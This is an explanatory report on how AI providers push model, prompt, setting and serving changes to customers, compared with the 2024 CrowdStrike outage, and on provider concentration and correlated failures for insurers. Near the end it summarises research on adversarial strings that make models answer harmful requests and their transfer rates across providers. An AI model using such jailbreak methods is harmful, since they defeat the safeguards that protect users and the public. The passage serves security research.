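# Pushed AI model updates compared with the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

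## What failed in July 2024, and what is a pushed AI update?

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Aon's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), a briefing for insurers, cites press reports of postponed hospital procedures, disrupted emergency call centres and more than 3,000 cancelled flights. Repair took days because staff had to work on many of the machines one at a time.

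Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models can also change their products for all customers at once. A pushed update is a change that a provider makes or delivers without each customer choosing to install it. CrowdStrike's file was a pushed update, and so is an AI company's overnight replacement of the model behind a chatbot or programming assistant. People who compare the two want to know whether one AI supplier's bad update could break the systems of many separate organisations at once.

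### How one file stopped the machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon puts a program called the sensor on each laptop, desktop or server to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies use kernel drivers because they can observe the whole system, start before most malicious software does, and resist an intruder who tries to switch them off. But kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". If a word processor tries to read memory it has no right to, Windows closes the word processor, but if a kernel driver does so, Windows stops the whole machine.

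CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which are files of detection data that the sensor matches against, went out much faster. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), that the company released 10 to 12 of these every day and sent them "to all customers in one session". He said the company had not treated them as code because they held only configuration information. Gergely, in *The biggest-ever global outage*, an engineer's newsletter written in the week after the crash, noted that customers could not block such a change or try it on a few machines first. Staying a version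 behind protected customers only if the older sensor predated the feature that failed.

That feature arrived in February 2024 with version 7.11 of the sensor. It inspected named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another and that attackers also use. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the file that defined the feature, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. For months the mismatch had no effect, because every detection rule had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor didn't need the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard there. A stress test on 5 March passed, and the four rules that the company released in March and April worked as intended.

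On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more, written to catch malicious pipes that attackers had recently begun to use. One required a particular match in the 21st field. The company's Content Validator checked the new file against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and passed it, but the sensor on customers' machines had built a list of only 20. At the next pipe event the sensor read past the end of the list, treated what it found there as a memory address and tried to read from that address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed. Microsoft confirmed from its own crash reports that the sensor's driver had read outside its permitted memory. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) describes the sensor as following a configuration with "no corresponding definition of what to do".

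CrowdStrike blames a combination of the miscount, the lack of a check that reads stayed inside the list, and the lack of a test that put something other than a wildcard in the last field. Fixing any one of these would have prevented the outage. The file itself was small, routine and correct by the company's own standard.

AI played no part in the outage. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike ships them in new versions of the sensor, separately from the content files. When the committee's chairman asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, Meyers said it had not. So any lessons from the outage about AI models are by analogy.

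### Seventy-eight minutes, then ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes could have received it. Microsoft's early estimate of 8.5 million affected machines was less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the breadth of the disruption to CrowdStrike's use by businesses that run critical services.

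After 05:27 CrowdStrike's servers had a good file, but a machine had to stay running long enough to download it. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Some recovered after several attempts. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, since a wired machine gets online sooner than one on wifi. For the rest, Microsoft's *KB5042421* prescribes a manual repair: start Windows in safe mode, which loads a minimum of software, delete the file whose name begins C-00000291, and restart. A machine with an encrypted disk might also need its recovery key. Ordinary office workers could seldom do this alone, so IT departments had to do it. Gergely describes one administrator's photograph of 120 laptops, part of the 2,000 he hoped to repair in a weekend.

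On 22 July CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques, which Meyers testified were responsible for most of the recovery. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), one of these added the bad file to the company's cloud list of known threats, which could stop a machine from repeatedly restarting if its network connection was good enough. By 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. CrowdStrike adds that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July it was close to normal. However, it includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still out of action on that date may have been higher than 1%.

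### The parts of an AI service

The AI models discussed here are mostly language models, programs that take in text and continue it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it calculates with (billions of them in a large model), until the continuations are useful. To answer a request, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The output therefore depends on the weights, the input text, and the software and chips that run these steps.

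The model's input includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words. It might tell the model to answer in French, avoid certain subjects, or act as a travel agent. Whoever builds the product writes the system prompt, and the user usually doesn't see it.

Most businesses that use a leading model reach it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. They do not hold a copy of the model. An insurer, for example, might build a tool that sends each claim letter to the provider with some instructions, gets a summary back, and files it. This tool is a dependent application, because the insurer wrote it and runs it, but it stops being useful if the model behind it goes wrong. When the provider changes its system, the insurer has no update to install, and the tool's next request is answered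 by the changed system.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The harness is the software that manages the model's prompts, memory and tools. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a request to use one. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, often for dozens of rounds. The model itself only produces text, which the harness turns into actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. Some harnesses belong to the customer, and others are programs from the AI provider that run on the customer's machine. A provider that updates such a program automatically is doing something very similar to what CrowdStrike did with its sensors.

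### Six kinds of pushed change

Providers can change each of these parts without asking their customers. The changes have different causes and effects, but people often describe them all as "the model got worse".

**New weights.** The provider trains the model further, or trains a new one, and serves the result under the name customers already use. Every answer depends on the same set of numbers, the weights, so training aimed at one habit, such as giving shorter replies, can unintentionally change others. Engineers cannot identify these side effects by inspecting the weights, so they have to test the new model.

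**Editing the system prompt** can mean rewriting just a few sentences. The next conversation starts under the new instructions, while the weights stay the same. This kind of update is the most similar in form to the CrowdStrike file. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes content files as configuration data and inputs to existing rules, and a system prompt likewise steers an existing program without altering it. The edit mostly affects the provider's own products, such as its chat app, because companies that use the API generally write their own system prompts.

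A provider can **change a default setting**, which applies when a customer's request doesn't specify a value. On many recent models, one such setting controls how much intermediate reasoning the model generates before it answers. Lowering that default makes answers faster and cheaper to produce, but may make them worse on hard problems. The change would affect the insurer in the example only if its programmers had never set the value themselves.

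A provider can change a model's output by changing the software or hardware that runs it, even if the weights, prompts and settings stay the same. Large providers run a model on many chips, sometimes of several designs, and revise the software to save money or time. Chips round their arithmetic, and a slight difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words is picked, which then changes the rest of the answer. Most such differences are harmless. However, a bug in the step that picks the next fragment of text can do a lot of harm, because the software may print the wrong word even when the model has calculated sound probabilities.

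**A changed safety filter or routing rule.** Providers often surround a model with separate software. A safety filter, which may itself be a smaller AI model, blocks requests or answers it classes as dangerous. A routing rule decides which of several models handles a request. If the provider tightens the filter, the insurer's tool might start refusing to summarise claims about chemical burns. If the provider changes the routing rule, the same letter sent to the same address may go to a cheaper model without any change to the insurer's code.

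**Withdrawal of a model** means that the provider stops offering it, either on a published schedule or abruptly. Requests then either return an error, which stops the application at once, or go to a successor model, which in effect gives the customer new weights.

One release may combine several of these, such as a new model with a new system prompt and a new default, and a customer who then sees worse results will struggle to tell which part is responsible. An update is not pushed when a company reads about a new model, tests it and chooses to move its application across. A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't get pushed updates either, because it receives nothing from the developer unless it downloads it.

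### Five features to compare

The scale of the July 2024 outage came from a combination of five features. An AI update might have only some of them, so a general claim that AI is "the next CrowdStrike" is hard to assess without considering each feature separately.

The outage began in a component shared by airlines, hospitals and banks that had little else in common. They all ran the same sensor, which read the same file using code that contained a counting error. With a pushed AI update, the shared component is a model on the provider's computers. It matters how many applications rely on the model and how much each one delegates to it.

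CrowdStrike made the file available to all its customers at once, so no small first group could reveal the crash before the others received the file. The company has since adopted staged rollout for content updates, releasing them to successively larger groups with checks in between. An AI provider can likewise switch all its traffic to a new version at once or start with a small share.

Falcon also had privileged access. Its sensor ran in the kernel, so a bad memory read crashed the whole machine, whereas the same error in an ordinary program would have closed only that program. A language model has no such access by default. Its harness determines its privileges, which may be limited to returning text or may extend to a company's files, email and servers. The possible harm also differs, because the CrowdStrike sensor could only halt the machine, while an agent that behaves badly can keep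 using its access.

The failure was an obvious crash, with blue screens. Engineers use the term fail-stop for a system that visibly halts when something goes wrong. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes. A system that fails silently keeps running but gives worse or wrong results. Of the six kinds of AI change, all except withdrawal can fail this way. For example, the insurer's summaries might leave out a detail more often than before, and a clerk who reads a few each day might not notice for weeks.

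CrowdStrike corrected its own servers in a little over an hour, but most of the cost came afterwards, because the bad file remained on individual machines in offices and airports. An AI provider can correct a model's next answer for everyone who calls it by going back to the earlier version. This does not recall emails an agent sent under the faulty version or restore records it overwrote.

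## How does a provider's change reach the applications that depend on it?

A request to a provider's API normally includes a model name. The insurer's programmers put that name in the claims tool when they built it, and the tool has sent it with every letter since. The provider's computers look up the name and pass the letter to the weights currently assigned to it. Whether the tool can change overnight therefore depends mostly on whether the provider may assign the name to different weights, and how much warning it gives.

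Some model names refer to fixed, dated versions called snapshots, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Others are aliases, such as gpt-realtime-mini, which the provider can point to a newer version.

### Aliases

Both of those names belong to a small OpenAI model for spoken conversation. OpenAI lists two snapshots of it, from October and December 2025, and tells developers that a snapshot lets them "lock in a specific version of the model". According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released the December snapshot on 15 December but kept the alias, the short name without a date, pointing to the October one until 13 January 2026. During those four weeks, developers could call the new version by its date and compare the two. Applications that used the alias then moved to the December model without their owners installing anything. An owner who disliked the result could return to the October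 model by writing its date into the code.

OpenAI's alias chat-latest gives developers no such interval. It points to the model ChatGPT's subscribers are currently using, which OpenAI released or updated six times between May and November 2026. OpenAI warns that this model will change regularly, and recommends other models for production, meaning software that a business relies on. A developer who uses chat-latest anyway lets OpenAI decide when the model changes, and may learn of a change only by reading the changelog that day.

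Google offers what Google Cloud calls auto-updated aliases, which are model names that can be switched to a newer model. ModelsLab, an AI vendor writing for developers considering leaving Google, reports that a name ending in "-latest" switched "silently" to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March 2026. It says Google shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro three days later.

Some undated model names always refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes claude-opus-4-5 as the undated name of one particular model, and as due to retire together with the dated name. Developers have to read each provider's documentation to find out which names can switch to a different model.

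### Snapshots and retirement

Providers eventually retire old model versions. Anthropic says it does this to free capacity for new models, and it gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released ones. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail with a 404 error, the code a web server returns for a missing page. Google Cloud typically returns the same error for its retired models.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants and image models. It may withdraw a preview model, which it offers for early use, with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In some cases, a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

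In practice, the notice providers give before retiring a model varies. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, whereas in 2025 it had given just over six months' notice for Claude Opus 3. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models.

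Google's notice periods range from weeks to a day. In its change log, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google gave users of the Imagen 4 image generators nine weeks' notice. In an entry dated 11 November 2025, it announced that it would shut down two previews of its Veo 3 video model on 12 November. Users of those previews had one day's notice, unless Google had warned them earlier through another channel.

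If the provider gives enough notice, customers can choose when to switch models, up to a deadline that the provider sets. Careful customers will test the new model and switch on different days, so a fault in it would not reach all of them at once. Customers who miss the notice will all have their applications stop working on the day of the deadline, but they will find out immediately.

Besides its weights, the successor can differ in its default settings and in the requests it accepts. Unless a request specifies otherwise, GPT-5 does a medium amount of intermediate reasoning and GPT-5.1 does none. An application that had never set the value would keep working after the switch, but with less reasoning behind its answers. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change "temperature", a control on how much chance enters the choice of each word, from its default. A tool that changed it with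 Sonnet 4.5 gets an error from the recommended replacement until someone edits the tool.

Sometimes a customer tests the replacement model, finds it worse and still has to switch. In May 2026 a company that runs AI telephone agents in Romanian described its case on OpenAI's developer forum, in a post titled *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*. It had chosen the October 2025 snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini after thousands of hours of testing, and was installing its product at a few dozen locations for one client. The newer model behind the alias spoke worse Romanian. In one test it told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, although the company's data listed none. Another forum member advised staying on the old snapshot, then withdrew the advice because OpenAI had scheduled that snapshot to shut down on 23 July. A larger model might have done better but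 cost about three times as much.

On 20 July, three days before the October snapshot was due to shut down, OpenAI announced that it would also retire the replacement, shutting down both the December snapshot and the alias in January 2027.

WebPlanning-AI, which sells voice-driven planning software, tested three versions of the larger gpt-realtime model on its own set of spoken commands and posted the results in *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*. The August 2025 snapshot succeeded 98–100% of the time, the next version about 75%, and the one after that 0–20%. The company was asking for the old version to stay, so the results may understate how well the newer versions perform, and the tasks were unusually rigid. But an update that improves a model on average can still make it useless for a particular customer, who has to discover this before the old version is withdrawn.

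Pinning a model doesn't protect an application if the provider withdraws the interface around it. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, an older interface for building agents, in August 2026. It also set 30 November as the end date for reusable prompts, which are instructions that customers stored on OpenAI's servers and referred to by an identifier. Developers had to change the code of any application that depended on either, whichever model snapshot it used.

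### Automatic upgrades on cloud platforms

Many companies buy AI models through a large cloud provider. On Microsoft's Azure, a customer creates a deployment, which is its own named installation of a model, and chooses one of three upgrade policies. The first moves the deployment to a new default version as soon as Microsoft designates one. The second moves it when the current version expires. The third never moves it, so the deployment returns errors once its model retires.

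The customer chooses the policy, perhaps years in advance, and Microsoft later sets the date. Under the first two policies, the application keeps working after the model is retired without anyone changing it, but it may then be running on a model that nobody at the company has tested. If the customer opts out, the application's behaviour stays predictable until the retirement date, but the application then stops working if nobody has acted.

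Microsoft supports these automatic upgrades only for its Standard deployment types, not for customers who have reserved a fixed amount of computing capacity. The consultancy Private DevOps, writing about GPT-4o's retirement on Azure in October 2026, described the automatic upgrades as rolling out region by region and pointed out that reserved deployments had to be migrated by hand. Teams that had reserved capacity to ensure steady service were therefore the most exposed to a sudden stop.

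Cloud platforms can also retire a model on a different date from the company that made it. Anthropic sets retirement dates for its own API and some cloud versions of Claude, while Amazon sets them for its Bedrock service and Google sets them for the version of Claude it manages. Two banks that use the same model through different sellers might lose it on different days. This makes planning harder for customers, but it also means that one retirement date doesn't affect all of them.

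### Chat products

People who use ChatGPT in a browser can't select a model version by date in code. They choose from a menu, and OpenAI can change what a menu entry does. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on 6 August that paying subscribers would get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with more reliable facts and more focused answers, under the same name. It also announced a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for users on the free plan.

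That day OpenAI also updated chat-latest, so the change reached API customers who used that alias as well as ChatGPT's subscribers. In the same changelog entry, OpenAI recommended a separate API model, gpt-5.6-sol, for production. So for a time, "GPT-5.6 Sol" in ChatGPT and gpt-5.6-sol in the API were apparently not quite the same model. An employee who tries out a task in ChatGPT may be testing a different model from the one the company's software will call.

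Models are also retired faster in ChatGPT than through the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from the product. The announcement did not change the API, and businesses that used GPT-4o through it had nearly a year longer.

Providers tend to release new models in stages. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to paying users in July 2026, it warned that availability might vary during the rollout and that workplace access could depend on an administrator's settings.

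### Coding tools and hosted agents

A coding harness such as OpenAI's Codex runs on the programmer's own computer. If such a tool updates itself, it checks the provider's server for a newer version when it starts, or at intervals, then downloads any new version and uses it from the next start. The provider decides when to publish, and each machine picks up the change at its next check, so a laptop closed over the weekend gets it on Monday. A company can turn off the automatic check, if the tool allows it, and distribute versions that its own staff have tried.

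That freezes only the program, while the model runs on the provider's computers and the choice of models can depend on the user's account. When OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, it appeared in Codex's model list as the rollout reached each account, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026). OpenAI warned that some subscribers might see Terra at a medium setting instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at a light one.

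OpenAI also runs the Codex harness itself for customers who use its Agents API, which opened for public testing in September 2026. The harness condenses long conversations to fit the model's input, and on 30 October OpenAI made it do this in the background by default. This can increase the number of tokens (word fragments) the customer pays for. Customers could switch back, but any who had never set the option got the new behaviour without installing anything.

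### Speed compared with July 2024

| Change | Who chooses the moment | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike content file, 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike | Available to all customers at once; machines online during 78 minutes could receive it |
| Alias moved to a new model | Provider | At the next request after the switch |
| Snapshot retired | Customer, until the provider's deadline | Gradually during the notice period, then at once for those who have not moved |
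| Azure automatic upgrade | Microsoft, under a policy the customer selected | Region by region |
| New model in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Account by account |
| Self-updating coding tool | Provider, unless the customer turns updates off | As each machine checks for a new version |

An alias move could be quicker than CrowdStrike's release because the customer's machine has nothing to download. OpenAI's changelog gives only the day of each move, so it doesn't show whether all the traffic switched at once or over several hours.

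The releases to ChatGPT accounts and Azure regions are slower, so someone watching for faults has time to notice one before it spreads. However, a provider may stagger a launch because it is short of chips, and continue it regardless of what the first users experience. Neither OpenAI's phrase about availability nor Private DevOps' description of Azure's schedule mentions a check between one group and the next.

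As with CrowdStrike's file, the supplier controls the timing of these changes. For most of the AI routes, though, customers can choose a slower option and the provider tells them about it, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no slower option for content updates.

### What a pinned version leaves open

In June 2025, after OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model, customers suspected that the company had swapped in a cheaper version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, replied that the weights were the same and that the company never silently changed models in its API, with one exception, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest (quoted in Willison, 2025).

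Read literally, this covers the weights but not the software that runs them. In February 2026 OpenAI revised that software for API customers, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex ran about 40% faster. The company said that the model and its weights had not changed, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. Most customers were presumably pleased, but applications that had chosen GPT-5.2 were moved to different serving software on a date that OpenAI picked.

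A change of this kind can affect a model's answers. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the model can use. The bug had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. In March it had fixed a smaller bug of the same sort in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. Both changes were improvements, but a faulty change would reach customers by the same path, as bugs in the software that serves Anthropic's Claude models did in 2025.

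The provider may also add to the text that the model receives. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave the correct current date through the API although Willison had not supplied it, and that adding his own system prompt didn't remove the hidden date. In February 2026, a developer posted *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer was testing a scheduling agent that had to treat every test as taking place on 6 February. One dated snapshot of GPT-5.2 did so, but a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini stated with high confidence that it was 12 February. The same snapshot could therefore give a different answer the next day, although the customer had changed nothing.

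Filters and monitors are also separate from the model snapshot. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring that looks for signs of misbehaviour while an agent works and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made this monitoring stricter, some agents that used to finish their tasks might stop partway, even though the customer's request still named the same model.

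Occasionally a provider redirects requests for one named version to another. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, includes a notice about Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, a model that generates video. From 3 December 2026, requests for version 1.1 would go automatically to version 1.2, at the newer version's prices. A developer who had specified "1.1" might reasonably have expected either that version or an error. NekroAgent, a service that relays requests to Google's models, tells its users that Google redirects older model names to newer ones after discontinuing the older models. NekroAgent is a minor source, but the Omni notice is consistent with its description.

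Redirection keeps the application running, which many owners would prefer to a 404 error. But it also makes a retirement, normally the only change that is obvious to owners, as easy to miss as an alias move. An owner who ignored the retirement notice would see no error to prompt a test of the new version.

A customer can pin a model snapshot and still be affected when the provider revises the serving software or a filter. Companies that delayed updates to CrowdStrike's sensor were in much the same position, because they still received the content file. In both cases, the customer controls the part that changes rarely and publicly, while the supplier controls the part that it changes often.

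Staying on an older version can still help, as it did for companies whose CrowdStrike sensors predated the faulty feature. September's image bug affected only GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and February's faster software applied only to the two GPT-5.2 models. Customers on other versions were unaffected until a change applied to their version.

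## How many applications could one faulty change hit, and who bears the loss?

When a provider points an alias to a different model version or revises its serving software, the change reaches every application that uses that alias or software. The number of applications depends on how customers divide among providers and among each provider's models, and nobody publishes a count. The available estimates measure spending, usage or the number of companies using each provider, and writers often confuse these measures.

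### Where the 80% figure comes from

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at any one of them would hit thousands of insurance customers at once. Their source is *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), a market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures.

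Tully and colleagues at Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language-model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. These are shares of spending, not deployments. With help from an outside research firm, they surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 about what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company and compared the result with published financial figures.

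Measuring in dollars gives the most weight to the customers who buy the most text from the models. Programming tools use a lot of it, and Menlo put Anthropic's share of that market at 54%. A hospital's appointment assistant that sends a few thousand short requests a day would barely affect the total, although patients would notice if it started giving them wrong dates.

Elsewhere in their report, Trout and colleagues describe the figure more accurately, as a share of the enterprise API market. They also say that "currently nobody is systematically tracking" the share of agents that rely on the same three providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) fills a small part of that gap. It examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

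Other estimates give a similar total but disagree about who is ahead. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) measured production usage instead of spending. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 organisations that use its software to monitor their AI applications. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at large companies for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*.

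| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated US enterprise spending on model APIs | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Enterprise production usage | 25% | 32% | 20% | 77% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Activity on its own monitoring platform | 55% | 7% | 13% | 76% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Spending by 100 large companies | about 56% | not given | not given | not given |

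Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and the company each firm invested in came first in that firm's survey. Both firms disclose these investments. Their samples also differ, since Andreessen Horowitz left out startups, including the AI coding companies that spend heavily on models.

### How far one change would reach

The total for three providers overstates the reach of a single change, because a faulty update from Anthropic doesn't affect OpenAI's models. The share of companies using the same model is more useful, and Wang and colleagues' survey has enough data to estimate it. Of the companies surveyed, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. Among OpenAI's customers, 46% had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro in production, and among Anthropic's, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Multiplying gives about 36% of the companies for the OpenAI pair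 and 33% for the Anthropic pair. These estimates assume that the percentages describe the same group of customers, and the sample was neither large nor random.

So in January 2026, a fault shared by one company's two newest models might have reached about a third of these large firms. Some would have been using the models to run an important product, and others a minor internal chatbot.

Many companies also depend on a model they didn't choose. Menlo estimates that businesses bought 76% of their AI applications in 2025 and built the rest. If an insurer buys its claims tool from a software vendor, the vendor picks the model, and the insurer may not know which one. Two insurers with different vendors can therefore share a model, and neither would see this in its list of suppliers.

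The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 118 firms responded. The top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

The Bank's 44% is half of Menlo's 88%, partly because the Bank asked about every kind of AI. Large general-purpose models made up only 17% of reported uses, and a bank's fraud detector may well come from a specialist or from its own staff. The Bank's survey is also two years old. Outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022, and firms expected this dependence to grow. According to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, respondents expected critical outside suppliers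 to add more to systemic risk over the next three years than anything else. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank told a parliamentary committee that it would repeat the survey in 2026 and that an industry group it had set up was studying concentration among model providers.

The CrowdStrike outage is a reason to be cautious about all such percentages. Microsoft estimated that the faulty file hit less than 1% of Windows machines. Gartner, a market research firm, put CrowdStrike's share of 2023 revenue from endpoint protection (software that guards individual computers) at roughly 15%, well behind Microsoft's. Yet Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the crash disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. The machines that failed included those used to check in passengers and open patients' records. A provider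 with 20% of the AI market could do more damage than one with 40% if its customers used it for tasks that other work depends on.

### Why a shared supplier changes the risk

Suppose 10,000 companies each run one AI application, and each application has a one in a thousand chance of failing badly on any day. An average of 10 applications will fail each day, whether or not the companies share a supplier. If the failures are independent, the daily number will nearly always be between 1 and 20, and an insurer can use that range to set prices.

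If all 10,000 applications depend on one component and only that component can fail, there will be no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and 10,000 failures on the remaining day. The average is the same, 10 a day, but an insurer that holds only enough money for 20 claims will go bankrupt.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n applications each fail with probability p, and any two failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. In the example, independent failures give a standard deviation of about 3. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 32, because it applies to every pair among the 10,000 applications. Insurers therefore care about weak dependence that an individual customer could reasonably ignore.

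Researchers call widespread use of the same system monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can cause losses even when nothing breaks. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both, and every ranking contains some errors. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

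If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list, and the later firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have ranked the candidates independently, and might have put first a strong candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this benefit can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Each firm can do better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two can make worse hires overall than if both had kept their evaluators. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage is modest, since a sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone even when everyone uses it.

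Companies that choose AI models face a similar incentive. Each has good reason to pick the best model available, but its choice makes a fault in that model slightly worse for the whole economy. No single customer bears that added loss, so customers have little reason to spread out across providers for each other's sake.

### Whether different models fail together

A customer whose model goes wrong can switch to another provider if that provider's model works. Programmers have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer most of the programs gave.

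Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) explained why the teams' mistakes would overlap. Some inputs are harder than others, and every team is more likely to make mistakes on the hard ones. In their model, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, and p is the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs written separately both fail on a randomly chosen input with probability p² + Var(θ), where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies. This equals p², the value for independent failures, only if every input is equally hard.

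Suppose programs fail on 1% of easy inputs and 50% of hard ones, and one input in ten is hard. The average failure rate is 5.9%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.35% of inputs. They actually fail together on 2.5%, seven times as often. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program, written by students at two universities, on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

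Commercial AI systems have the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers three years of answers from competing companies' paid services for recognising images, speech and text. Across 11 test datasets, all the services failed on the same item more often than chance would predict from their individual error rates. When one service improved, it seldom did so on the items that every rival also got wrong.

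The result holds for language models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies.

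Attacks can carry over from one company's model to another's. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that would make freely downloadable models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked on 88% of the test requests to GPT-3.5, 54% of those to GPT-4 and 2% of those to Claude 2. Providers have since replaced these models. The variation between models matters more than the exact rates, because some pairs of models shared the weakness and others barely did.

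These studies concern weaknesses that models have all along, whereas a faulty update introduces a new fault at one company. If OpenAI broke its image encoding, Google's model would still read images as well as before. Switching to a second provider should therefore help with a faulty update but do little for requests that are simply hard. A company that uses another provider's model to review the first model's answers will also miss some errors, because the two models tend to make the same ones.

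In practice, few customers may be able to switch quickly. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies they studied were testing or running models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. But the companies used them for different jobs. OpenAI led in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. A company that uses one provider for support and another for programming has no backup for either. A later section on remedies discusses whether fallback models work well enough to rely on.

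### Three kinds of accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is an insurer's exposure to many claims from one cause, such as a hurricane. Insurers limit hurricane losses by not selling all their policies on the same stretch of coast. Software failures aren't confined to one area, so insurers must work out which customers use the same software.

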